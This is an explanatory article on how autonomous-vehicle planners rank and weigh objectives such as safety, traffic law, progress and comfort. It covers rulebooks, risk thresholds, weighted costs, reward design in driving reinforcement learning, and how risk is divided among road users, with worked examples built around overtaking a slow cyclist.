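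The order of priority is a preorder, which means that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. This allows three relations between two rules, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each. Avoiding collisions has strict priority over using turn signals correctly. Staying on the drivable surface and respecting lane direction have equal rank. The safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable, meaning that the rulebook does not rank them against each other.

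The order among rules then gives an order among outcomes. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less:

$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is some } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

Suppose a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. If avoiding collisions ranks above obeying lane markings, the car crosses. Censi and colleagues then add an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, so that both trajectories end in a collision. They split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault above avoiding those that others cause. The car now stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. It would do so even if that hurt more people, because this ranking puts legal fault ahead of harm.

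### Working down the list

If designers rank every rule strictly above or below every other, the result is a lexicographic order, named after the way dictionaries sort words by the first letter, then the second, and so on. The planner can then find the best trajectory with a cascade of optimisations. If $c_i(\tau)$ is how badly trajectory $\tau$ violates rule $i$, counting from the top, step $i$ solves

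$$c_i^* = \min_{\tau} c_i(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j(\tau) = c_j^* \;\text{ for every } j < i$$

The planner keeps only the trajectories that violate the top rule least. Among those, it keeps only the ones that violate the second rule least, and it continues this way down the list.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, illustrate this with a broken-down vehicle blocking a lane. Avoiding collisions comes first, then making progress, then staying in the lane. They grade each violation in whole-number levels:

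| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Passes, gets furthest, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stays in its lane without colliding | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Stays in its lane and collides | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The first step removes the trajectory that collides. The second removes the one that stays in its lane, because it makes too little progress. The third picks the trajectory that passes and returns to its lane.

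With this ranking, a car would also cross the line to pass the Delft cyclist. But the full planner Halder and colleagues tested has 12 rules, with staying in the lane sixth and keeping to a schedule last. It also has a rule about keeping up with the flow of traffic, but that rule does not apply when someone slow is ahead in the same lane. The delay behind the cyclist would therefore count only against the schedule rule, and the car would follow for as long as it could without breaking a higher rule. Both rankings are sensible for the scenes their designers had in mind, but they lead to opposite behaviour behind the cyclist.

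### No exchange rate

A planner that takes small risks into account can still stay behind the cyclist, even if progress ranks above lane law. Suppose overtaking adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a collision compared with following. Avoiding collisions is the top rule, so the cascade discards overtaking in its first step, before it considers the delay, even if the delay is 12 hours.

Ten million such manoeuvres would cause about one extra collision and save 10 minutes each, or about 190 years of travel time in total. People could reasonably reject that trade, especially since the cyclist bears much of the risk and gains little from it. But strict priority would still rule out the manoeuvre if the risk were one in ten billion, when the time saved per collision would be a thousand times larger.

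The underlying problem is that a lexicographic order never lets a large improvement on a lower rule make up for a small loss on a higher one. Halder and colleagues give a numerical example in which violations of 3.005 and 100 on two rules rank ahead of violations of 3.006 and 2. The difference of 0.001 on the first rule decides the ranking, despite the difference of 98 on the second. When violations vary continuously, a single score generally cannot reproduce such an order. Each possible level of violation of the top rule would need its own range of scores, and the number line cannot hold that many ranges without overlap.

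The same logic applies before the journey starts. Any trip is more likely to hurt someone than leaving the car parked, so if the top rule is to minimise the probability of a collision, the best option is never to set off.

Strict priority also makes the decision depend on differences in risk that are too small to estimate. Following the cyclist has risks of its own, since another driver might hit the back of a car moving at 5 km/h. If the software estimated that this risk was slightly higher than the risk of overtaking, the same ranking would favour overtaking, for a reason unrelated to the 12 minutes. No planner can reliably measure a difference of one in ten million from a few seconds of sensor data, so estimation errors would often determine the choice.

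Many planners avoid the problem by predicting only one future. In the tests by Halder and colleagues, the software assumes that other road users keep their current speed, and a trajectory either collides in that prediction or doesn't. Overtaking on an empty road then counts as free of collision risk, and the planner moves on to the next rule. The car can drive only because the software treats a small risk as zero, even though nobody has decided that the risk is acceptable.

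### Setting a tolerable level of risk

Wongpiromsarn makes that decision explicit. In a risk-aware rulebook, the designer gives each rule a risk measure $\rho$ and a threshold $\gamma$, and the planner compares trajectories by

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(r_\tau) - \gamma,\; 0\}$$

Here $r_\tau$ is the violation that trajectory $\tau$ might lead to, which is uncertain because other people's behaviour is unpredictable. Every risk below the threshold counts as zero, so trajectories below it tie and are compared on the next rule. According to Wongpiromsarn, this prevents "over-optimization of higher-priority rules".

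In the cyclist example, let $\rho$ be the probability of a collision and set the threshold $\gamma$ at one in a million. If following and overtaking both carry a risk below $\gamma$, they tie on safety. The car still follows if the ban on crossing the line is the next rule. It overtakes if progress ranks above the ban, or if the law has an exception for slow cyclists, as in Britain. If $\gamma$ were one in a hundred million, the risk of overtaking would exceed it, and the car would follow if that were safer.

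Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how much risk is acceptable for the sake of progress. Saving one second justifies any increase in risk that stays below the threshold, while even saving an hour doesn't justify going above it. The threshold also applies to each decision separately, so a fleet that overtook a million times a day and used the whole one-in-a-million allowance each time would have about one collision a day.

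The choice of risk measure also matters. Wongpiromsarn describes a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a one in 1,000 chance that somebody enters the road whatever the car does. Others may take slowing down as an invitation to cross, so even gentle braking raises the chance to one in 100, and hard braking to one in 50. Many planners treat other people's movements as independent of the car's and would miss this effect.

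The car has four options. It can carry on, slow gently at 1 m/s², brake hard enough to stop within the 25 metres, or keep its speed and move 1 metre sideways, which avoids a collision even if somebody steps out. The rulebook ranks avoiding pedestrians first and keeping to the lane second, with traffic flow and passenger comfort below them. It measures the severity of a collision by the square of the impact speed. The ranking stays the same in every row below:

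| What the designer tolerates | Best trajectory |
| --- | --- |
| A collision chance of up to 1 in 1,000 | Carry on |
| Less than that, and a lane deviation under 1 metre | Brake to a stop |
| Less than that, and a lane deviation of 1 metre | Move sideways |
| A worst-case impact at 13.2 m/s but not at 15 m/s, and a lane deviation under 1 metre | Slow gently |

The last row is odd, because slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely as carrying on does. Slowing gently wins because a worst-case measure depends only on how bad the worst outcome is, not on how likely it is. Value at risk, the measure used in the first row, doesn't account for how severe the outcomes beyond its cut-off are, so a fatal impact and a light one can count the same. A third measure, conditional value at risk, averages the outcomes in the worst part of the distribution, so it reflects both severity and likelihood.

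Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every setting. The designer still has to supply the scenarios and their probabilities, the ranking, and a measure and threshold for each rule. The method guarantees consistency. Preferences can't be circular, and if a rejected trajectory has a lower excess risk under one rule, the chosen trajectory has a lower excess risk under another rule not ranked below the first. An engineer can therefore explain any decision to an investigator, although the explanation will often rest ultimately on a threshold that someone chose.

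### Rules that nobody has ranked

A rulebook may leave some pairs of rules unranked, and then some trajectories cannot be ranked against each other either. Censi and colleagues describe a car approaching an obstacle that it can squeeze past within its own lane or pass with proper clearance by crossing the lane boundary. Not getting stuck is the top rule and a short path is the bottom one, with lane keeping and clearance unranked between them. The rulebook rules out stopping behind the obstacle but does not determine which way the car should pass. The car would squeeze past if lane keeping ranked above clearance, and cross the boundary if the order were reversed.

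Censi and colleagues regard the gap as useful because it leaves developers free to settle details "that we do not care about". That is reasonable for small differences in path length, but if the obstacle is a cyclist, squeezing past within the lane means passing closer than 1.5 metres, which matters to the cyclist.

The planner needs a complete ranking of the rules before the drive because there is no time to settle their order on the road. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) relies on an earlier proof that designers can always extend a rulebook to a complete ranking without contradicting any preference it already contains. The best trajectory under the complete ranking is also one of the best under the original. But there are usually several possible extensions, and they can lead to different manoeuvres. If a regulator leaves two rules incomparable, either the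 developer chooses their order or the outcome depends on an accident of the software, such as which trajectory it finds first.

Giving rules equal rank can also leave two trajectories unranked. Under the formal definition, if each trajectory is slightly worse than the other on one of two equal rules, neither is better. Designers avoid this by merging the two rules into one. In a simulated motorway merge, Wongpiromsarn merges the rules for the vehicles in front and behind by taking whichever violation is larger, and merges two comfort rules with a weighted sum, so even a strict ranking can contain weights within a level.

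Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the main priorities after public discussion and developers resolve the rest. Any single ranking may still not match what people want, and Wongpiromsarn cites evidence that people disagree about the best way to drive.

### The cost of solving it in real time

The cascade needs one optimisation for each rule, or for each level if designers group the rules. It needs one more if the planner then optimises an ordinary objective, such as smoothness. With 12 rules and 10 decisions a second, the rules alone require 120 optimisations a second, which leaves about 8 milliseconds for each. At 20 decisions a second, that falls to about 4 milliseconds. Later optimisations are also harder, because each one adds a constraint that the rest must satisfy.

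Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) note in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* that cascades run about a thousand times a second when controlling the joints of a robot's body. Those problems are easier to solve because they have a single lowest point. Driving problems have several low points, because passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right can each be better than any similar path, while the paths in between lead to a collision.

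Halder and colleagues tested the cascade on 1,750 simulated traffic scenes from CommonRoad, a public benchmark. They wrote their 12 rules in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that returns a number. On a workstation, the cascade took 4.9 seconds on average to plan 3 seconds of driving, and in 51.3% of the scenes it found no valid solution. This version searched by random sampling and discarded every sample that failed to match the earlier results, which often left none. In principle the cascade always has an answer, because the best trajectory at one step is still available at the next, so a better solver might fail much less often.

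Their own planner avoids the cascade by combining the violation levels into a single whole number. In the broken-down vehicle example, a collision adds 32, each level of lost progress adds 4, and each level of lane violation adds 1. Lost progress and lane violations can add up to at most 27, so they can never outweigh a collision. The five trajectories in the table score 5, 6, 7, 20 and 48, the same order the cascade would give. The method works only because the levels are whole numbers with a fixed maximum.

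The planner took 0.38 seconds on average, which was about 13 times faster than the cascade but still allowed fewer than three decisions a second. Where the cascade succeeded, the two methods found solutions of nearly the same quality. The planner also treats two trajectories within the same level as tied, even if one is somewhat worse. This makes sense when one exceeds the speed limit by 0.5 km/h and the other by 1 km/h, but designers have to choose where each level begins.

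At a simulated junction, the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in. It left its lane for the ambulance because the ambulance rule ranks third and lane keeping ranks sixth. Halder and colleagues propose that a safety operator or an automated checker approve planned violations before the car carries them out, but at this speed only the checker could do so in time.

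Risk thresholds can save computing time as well as letting the car move. In Wongpiromsarn's merging test, the car had to join a lane between two vehicles under four levels of rules, with collisions at the top. The starting trajectory's collision risk was already below the threshold, so the algorithm finished that level in about 0.01 milliseconds. The whole search averaged 50.3 milliseconds, slightly over the 50-millisecond budget for making 20 decisions a second. But this average excludes the time spent estimating risk. Each search needed about 370 risk estimates, each based on simulated reactions from the other drivers. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces those simulations in practice.

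The fastest of these planners does not enforce strict priority. Hajieghrary and colleagues, at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, sorted nine families of rules into four tiers, which their model predictive controller handles in a single optimisation. The controller may exceed a limit by an amount called a slack, but this adds a penalty equal to the squared slack multiplied by the tier's weight. The weights are 100 million for safety, 100,000 for traffic regulation, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency.

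The developers tested the controller in simulation on 150 busy scenes from Waymo's public driving data, with other vehicles that reacted to the car. It planned 3 seconds ahead, 10 times a second, on one workstation. The median solve took 28 milliseconds, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds. With a 90-millisecond limit on the solver, the slowest took 104 milliseconds, slightly over the 100 available. About 12% of solves reached the limit and returned the best answer found by then. Some of those answers were physically impossible, in the worst case by 15.5 metres, so the software recalculated the car's next position from the steering and acceleration in the plan. The developers do not claim that the controller guarantees safety or timing.

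On 16 safety and traffic rules, the planner complied 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human driver's actions. It did worse on some rules, exceeding the speed limit and leaving the drivable surface about 2 percentage points more often. When the researchers gave all four tiers the same weight, the average gap to the human driver grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points, so the ordering helped, though not by much. The test provides little evidence about whether the planner would pass a slow cyclist on its own, because it used the human driver's recorded path as a weak guide and the second tier penalised it for straying more than 2 metres from that path.

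Unlike rules in a strict ranking, the tiers can be traded off against each other. Over a tenth of a second, the planner penalises coming 1.7 millimetres inside a 3-metre buffer around another road user as much as exceeding the speed limit by 1.1 km/h. This weighting heavily favours safety, but a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a small loss of clearance.

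## Adding all objectives into one weighted cost

The Torc controller can trade clearance against speed because it adds all its penalties into one number. Halder and colleagues describe weighting as the most common way to prioritise objectives in motion planning. In its simplest form, the weighted sum, a trajectory $\tau$ costs

$$C(\tau) = \sum_i w_i f_i(\tau)$$

where $f_i(\tau)$ measures how badly the trajectory does on objective $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that objective.

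### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of seconds of delay, with a weight of 1, and metres driven over the line, with a weight of 2. One metre over the line then adds as much to the cost as two seconds of delay, so the planner will cross whenever that saves more than two seconds per metre. Doubling both weights would not change any decision, because only their ratio matters.

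Passing the Delft cyclist at 30 km/h means driving about 24 metres on the wrong side of the line, and it saves 10 minutes over the kilometre. A planner that optimised over the whole kilometre would overtake if the penalty for each metre over the line were less than 25 seconds. A planner with an eight-second horizon would count only the 56 metres of progress it would lose by following the cyclist for that time, which are worth about 7 seconds, so it would overtake only if the penalty were less than 0.28 seconds a metre. With identical weights that set the penalty at two seconds a metre, the first planner would overtake and the second would stay behind the cyclist.

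The weights also determine how much delay counts as equal to a collision. In the earlier example, overtaking added a one-in-ten-million chance of a collision, which outweighed any delay under a strict ranking. With a weighted sum, the car would overtake if a collision counted for less than about 190 years of delay. This stops tiny risks from blocking every manoeuvre, but somebody has to choose the figure. A designer who adjusts the weights until the car seems to drive well is also choosing this figure, perhaps without calculating it.

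The weights are also awkward to handle. If an engineer switches from metres to centimetres when measuring how far the car crosses the line, the weight on that distance has to fall by a factor of 100 to keep the same meaning. Halder and colleagues add that tuning is laborious because good weights depend heavily on the scenario, people easily misread them, and objectives often need rescaling first. Crossing the line by a metre matters less on a straight, empty road than before a blind bend, but a fixed weight penalises both equally. Because the weights apply to objectives and not to people, the formula also penalises a minute's delay equally for the passenger and for a driver queueing behind, if it counts that driver at all.

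### Compromises that no weights can select

Some reasonable trajectories lose under every possible choice of weights. Suppose the car can follow the cyclist, overtake immediately, or wait for a better stretch of road and then overtake briefly. Score each option from 0 to 10 for delay and for crossing the line:

| Trajectory | Delay | Crossing | Weighted sum, equal weights | Larger weighted term, equal weights |
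| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Overtake immediately | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait, then overtake briefly | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Let the weight on delay be $w$ and the weight on crossing be $1-w$. Following has a weighted cost of $10w$, and overtaking immediately has a weighted cost of $10(1-w)$. These two costs always add up to 10, so the lower one is never above 5. The compromise has a weighted cost of $6w + 6(1-w) = 6$ for every $w$, so minimising the weighted cost never selects it.

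The compromise is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option does at least as well on both objectives and better on one. But on a plot of delay against crossing, it lies above the straight line between the two extremes, so one of the extremes always has a lower weighted sum, whatever the weights. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows how easily this happens when a vehicle can pass obstacles on different sides. In its example, most of the good trade-offs between a short path and a wide clearance are out of reach, and tuning the weights more finely doesn't help. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) gives a similar case, in which an indoor robot never passes between two obstacles, whatever the weights.

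A fleet operator who cares only about totals could argue that the compromise should lose. If half the cars followed and half overtook immediately, the average scores would be 5 for delay and 5 for crossing, which is better than 6 and 6. But each passenger gets one of the extremes, and many people would say a ten-minute delay is more than twice as bad as a five-minute one. A designer who agrees can square the scores before adding them. With equal weights, the weighted sum is then 50 for each extreme and 36 for the compromise, so the compromise wins. Part of the problem is therefore that the designer scored every minute of delay as equally bad.

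Wilde and colleagues propose a different remedy. Their planner minimises the largest weighted term instead of the sum:

$$C_{\max}(\tau) = \max_i w_i f_i(\tau) + \rho \sum_i f_i(\tau)$$

Here $\rho$ is a tiny number that breaks ties. With equal weights, the compromise now has a cost of 3 and each extreme has a cost of 5 (last column of the table). The compromise has the lowest cost for any delay weight between 0.375 and 0.625. In general, every Pareto-optimal trajectory has the lowest cost under some set of weights.

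They tested both formulas on a simulated three-lane road with one human-driven car nearby. The cost covered heading, lane position, speed and distance to the other car. From 200 random sets of weights, the weighted sum produced 22 distinct solutions, mostly variations on a few types of manoeuvre, and the weighted maximum produced 29. The largest gap between available trade-offs shrank from 0.52 with the weighted sum to 0.28 with the weighted maximum, on a normalised scale. The improvement was modest, and smaller than in their tests with static obstacles, where the number of solutions rose from 9 to 17 in one case and from 11 to 40 in another.

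Taking the maximum also has a drawback, because the planner compares options only by their worst term unless there is a tie. If the table had a fourth option with a delay of 6.1 and no crossing, that option would cost 3.05 with equal weights. The planner would still choose the compromise, which costs 3, and break the law to save 0.1 of delay.

The maximum can also be harder to compute. In continuous planning, such as MPC, it adds one variable and one constraint per objective, which is manageable. For planners that search a graph of short movements, Wilde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that solves every case exactly. On a graph with 2,000 points, a nearly exact method took about 250 times as long as an ordinary search, though still less than 3 seconds. A heuristic method found close-to-optimal paths in barely more time than the ordinary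 search.

Neither formula helps designers choose the weights. The planner in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) does not need weights set in advance, because it keeps a set of Pareto-optimal trajectories in a single search. But the vehicle can follow only one of them, so designers still need a rule for choosing it.

### Using weights to imitate a strict ranking

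Designers also use weights to imitate a strict ranking. They weight safety far above traffic law, and law far above comfort, for example at 100:10:1, and expect the higher tier to take priority in every conflict. This saves time because a weighted sum needs only one optimisation, unlike the lexicographic cascade.

Halder and colleagues note that weights equivalent to a strict ranking exist only under special conditions. One is convexity, which means that mixing any two allowed plans gives another allowed plan that costs no more than the same mix of their costs. A solver therefore can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, an August 2026 study from Torc, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues worked out exactly which weights match a strict ranking in convex problems.

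Their planner minimises

$$J(z) + \sum_i w_i V_i(z)$$

where $z$ is the plan, $J$ is the performance cost, such as the gap between actual and desired speed, and $V_i$ adds up the violations in tier $i$. A set of weights reproduces the ranking's choice if no other plan has a lower weighted cost. Each weight therefore has to be large enough that breaking a rule never pays.

Suppose a car has a single rule, a speed limit of 30 km/h. It gains 1 point for each km/h of speed and loses $w$ points for each km/h above the limit. If $w$ is greater than 1, the best speed is exactly 30 km/h, and raising $w$ to 1,000 does not change it. The ratio between weights matters only when rules conflict. If avoiding one unit of safety violation means accepting five units of legal violation, the car will choose safety only if the safety weight is more than five times the legal weight. In another situation, the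 necessary ratio might be 2 or 200.

Many controllers square the violation instead, because solvers handle smooth functions more easily. The car then loses $w(v-30)^2$ points at speed $v$, and its best speed is

$$v = 30 + \frac{1}{2w}$$

With $w = 1$ the car drives at 30.5 km/h, and with $w = 100$ at 30.005 km/h. It always slightly exceeds the limit, because a squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so a very small violation adds almost nothing to the total. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove the general result for convex problems: if the car would gain anything by breaking a rule that the ranking requires it to follow, no finite weight on a squared penalty reproduces the ranking exactly. The result applies to Torc's earlier controller, which squares its slacks.

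An excess of 0.005 km/h hardly matters on the road. In simulation, switching from linear to squared penalties significantly increased comfort violations but made no clear difference to safety.

### How the usual weights compare

The Torc researchers looked for weights that match a ranking, using a rulebook of 25 rules in three tiers (safety, law and comfort) and the driving simulator nuPlan. For each of 14 types of scene, they took a decision from recorded drives, solved the full cascade, and computed the region of weights that would have led to the same plan. They then chose the point furthest from the region's edges. This worked for 11 of the 14 types.

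In nine of those 11, the calibrated weights were nearly equal across the tiers, at about 1:1:1 or 2:1:1. The other two needed more separation than the usual 100:10:1, with ratios of 168:1:1 for following a slow vehicle and 1,503:1:1 for one kind of lane change.

The near-equal ratios are less informative than they look. The researchers allowed weights from 1 to 100 million, and in the three 1:1:1 cases the acceptable region filled most of that range. The middle of the region is therefore at 50 million for every tier, which makes the weights equal. In these cases the ratio hardly matters as long as every weight is large enough.

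That also explains where the usual weights went wrong. In a separate audit of 16 types of scene, the researchers checked weights of 1,000, 100 and 10. In 12 types, the ranking's best plan broke many comfort rules, which often means that no weights can match it exactly. In the other four, the usual weights fell inside the acceptable region only once. In two of the scenes where they failed, comfort needed a weight of at least 89 but had only 10. The designers had put safety far enough above comfort but had set comfort's weight too low relative to performance.

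### Weights that expire within seconds

Even well-chosen weights did not work for long. The researchers sampled the recorded drives every 2.5 seconds and collected 84 decisions. No single set of weights matched the ranking at every sampled moment in any of the 14 types of scene. The median set lasted one sampling interval. A set calibrated at one moment worked at another moment of the same drive in 85 of 219 comparisons.

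They then examined one drive behind a slow vehicle at the planner's full rate of ten decisions a second. The median set of weights failed at the next decision, a tenth of a second later, and no set lasted longer than 0.3 seconds.

The likely cause is that the rules limiting the car's plan change from moment to moment. The limit may be the gap to the vehicle in front at one moment, and the edge of the lane or the comfort limit on braking at the next. In the drive behind the slow vehicle, the set of rules at their limits changed between 140 of 143 consecutive decisions. Each change can alter how much one tier must worsen to improve another, and therefore which weights are needed. Weights carried over more often in scenes where this set stayed the same.

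Calibration had mixed effects on driving quality. Across 11 types of scene, the calibrated weights followed the ranking better than the usual weights in five, worse in four and equally well in two. But they reproduced the cascade's behaviour more closely. When the planner broke a legal rule, the cascade had broken the same rule at about the same time in 23% of cases with the usual weights and 46% with the calibrated ones.

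The Torc team also tried a planner that uses the calibrated weights until a monitor detects that they may have expired, and then runs the cascade. The monitor caught 55% of the lapses overall, but none of the 16 that occurred behind slow vehicles. The planner used the cascade for about a third of its decisions, yet it followed the ranking better than the cascade alone in nine of 11 types of scene. One possible reason is that finding the best plan ten times a second doesn't guarantee the best drive overall. The researchers treat this result as exploratory.

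None of these versions was fast enough for a vehicle, because the software had a tenth of a second to make each decision. The median decision took 1.1 seconds with calibrated weights, 6.1 seconds with the monitor and 10.9 seconds with the full cascade.

The theory holds only for convex problems, and driving isn't one. The software therefore approximates the car's motion with linear formulas near its current plan, and the guarantees apply to that approximation. This leaves out the main question in the Delft cyclist case, whether to follow or overtake, because the two are separate local minima of the cost and small adjustments to one never lead to the other. All the evidence comes from one simulator and one vehicle model, and Torc says it does not describe the company's production trucks.

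A mismatch with the ranking is a fault only if the designers wanted the ranking. If they meant their weights as exchange rates, a large gain in comfort should outweigh a tiny legal violation. But designers who use weights of 100:10:1 and tell a regulator that safety always comes first risk misleading the regulator, because a large enough gain in the other objectives could outweigh a small loss of safety.

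### What published rewards imply about crashes

Anyone who has the formula can work out how much of one objective it trades for another, even if its designers never did. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) for the rewards used in reinforcement learning. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so the same weighting problems arise. They reviewed 19 publications and examined 10 in detail, often after asking the researchers behind them for missing information.

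The simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. There was enough information to calculate both scores for nine of the 10 reward functions, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. In a 2019 system by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, the car lost 10 points for a collision but gained almost 5 points every tenth of a second at 18 km/h, so about 0.2 seconds of driving made up for a collision.

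Two reward functions passed, so Knox and colleagues used a finer test based on an indifference point. This is the success rate $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One of the two reward functions came from a 2018 system by Isele and colleagues that learned to cross junctions. Arriving scored 0.8, crashing −10.1 and staying put −1, because the car lost a little for every moment it waited. Driving and staying put score equally when the probability of a successful crossing, $p$, is 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing was about 20 metres long, so this reward favours driving as long as the car covers at least 0.11 km per collision. For the other reward function, from a 2019 system by Cai and colleagues for driving through crowds, the minimum was 1.02 km.

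None of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would still favour driving over parking even if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate such a teenager would. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the human figures count only crashes reported to the police, and one of the nine systems was built for a racing game, but the gap is too large to depend on these details.

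The penalties are low because a system that has just started learning crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better driver, or starting with a low penalty and raising it as the system improves. All eight research teams that described their design process to them had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

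Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded a style of driving instead of its results. Several, for example, penalised straying from the centre of the lane. Staying in the centre is usually sensible, but the penalty also applies when a car moves over to give a cyclist more room.

Knox and colleagues propose measuring everything in money, so that designers can add objectives without inventing weights. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. In the overtaking example, the time saved per extra collision was about 190 years, or 1.7 million hours. If every such collision were fatal, overtaking would be worthwhile if an hour were worth more than about $7. People may reject that conclusion, but using money at least makes the trade-off explicit. Other objectives are harder to price. Breaking a traffic law can lead to fines, time in court or prison,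 and there is no obvious way to convert these into one amount.

### Rewards since the audit

Reward design has improved in some respects since 2021, but published rewards still penalise crashes only lightly. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that designers still combined objectives poorly and ignored the driving context, and it called for a framework to validate rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists among the rewards in use a small bonus for every moment without a collision, which a parked car would collect indefinitely.

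The clearest improvement concerns loopholes. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found that an older reward taught cars to wait at green lights. It paid the car for driving at the right speed, and the right speed at a red light is zero, so the car earned points by standing still and waiting for the next red. Their replacement is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_k p_{t,k} - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in one step. Each factor $p_{t,k}$ is 1 if the car respects a soft rule, such as the speed limit, and lower if it doesn't. A collision ends the drive and costs a further $T = 1$. The whole route is worth 100 points, so the car can't earn points endlessly by waiting.

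With more training data as well as the new reward, their car scored 64 on a simulated driving benchmark, compared with 22 for the older system, and hit far fewer pedestrians and vehicles. Yet the new reward fails the audit's simplest test, because it gives a car that crashes halfway 50 − 1 = 49 points and a car that stays parked 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small for the familiar reason that a larger one could discourage the car from driving early in training.

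Their result also shows the limits of the parking test. A car that crashes halfway loses the other 50 points it could have earned, so it still has a strong incentive to arrive safely. The low penalty for crashing matters most when the car can make progress only by taking a risk, as may happen behind a slow cyclist.

The new reward has no term for delay. Jaeger and colleagues instead rely on the discount factor, a training setting that makes later rewards count for less, to give the car a reason to hurry. At a common value of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward a minute away for 0.2%. This technical setting therefore partly determines how readily the car breaks a soft rule to save time.

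Two other recent systems give fixed scores for arriving and crashing. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses +100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If we count only these scores and give a parked car 0, the indifference test shows how many arrivals make up for one crash:

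| Reward function | Arrivals that make up for one crash |
| --- | --- |
| Cai and colleagues, 2019 | 25 |
| Isele and colleagues, 2018 | 5 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, crash with a cyclist | 0.6 |
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* | 0.5 |
| Jaeger and colleagues, crash halfway | 0 |

The figures for the two systems with fixed scores are rough, because their rewards contain other terms. Safe reinforcement learning also usually limits risk separately, so the reward may not be the only restraint on the car. Still, penalising a collision with a cyclist at 0.6 times the reward for arriving is hard to defend as a statement of values.

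Some designers now penalise danger before a crash happens. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a risk term based on the RSS safe-distance model and arranges the objectives in levels. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in blocks of 3.2 seconds. A block with a collision scores −5 regardless of the car's progress, so within that block a crash is worse than standing still. But progress from earlier blocks still counts, so a long drive that ends in a crash can score higher than staying parked.

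All these systems were research projects tested in simulation. Waymo has not published the values of the rewards and penalties it uses in training, so nobody outside the company can test them the same way.

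## Dividing risk among road users

Most of the cost functions described so far treat a collision as a single bad event and give little weight to who would be hurt. Yet a car's speed and lane position keep shifting risk from one person to another, even on drives without a crash. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a car travelling between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Keeping further from the truck makes the car's passengers safer but puts the cyclist in more danger, and keeping further from the cyclist does the reverse.

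*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a 2014 Google patent on lane position. In one version, the car moves away from a truck even though this brings it closer to a small car on the other side. In another, it leaves extra room for vulnerable road users. These two policies would put different people at risk, although a patent doesn't show how a company's cars behave on the road.

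### Probability times harm

To compare such positions, a planner needs a measure of risk. The usual one multiplies the probability $p_i$ that person $i$ is in a collision by the estimated harm $H_i$ if it happens:

$$R_i = p_i H_i$$

Harm runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for the greatest possible injury.

Suppose a car passes a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. It can leave the cyclist 1 metre, or move 0.5 metres further out and leave 1.5 metres. Hitting the cyclist would do harm of 0.4 to the cyclist and none to the car's passenger. Hitting the oncoming car would do harm of 0.1 to the one person in each car. With invented but plausible probabilities, the risks, in millionths, are:

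| | 1 m from the cyclist | 1.5 m from the cyclist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of hitting the cyclist | 40 | 15 |
| Chance of hitting the oncoming car | 10 | 35 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 16 | 6 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 1 | 3.5 |
| Risk to the car's own passenger | 1 | 3.5 |
| Total risk | 18 | 13 |

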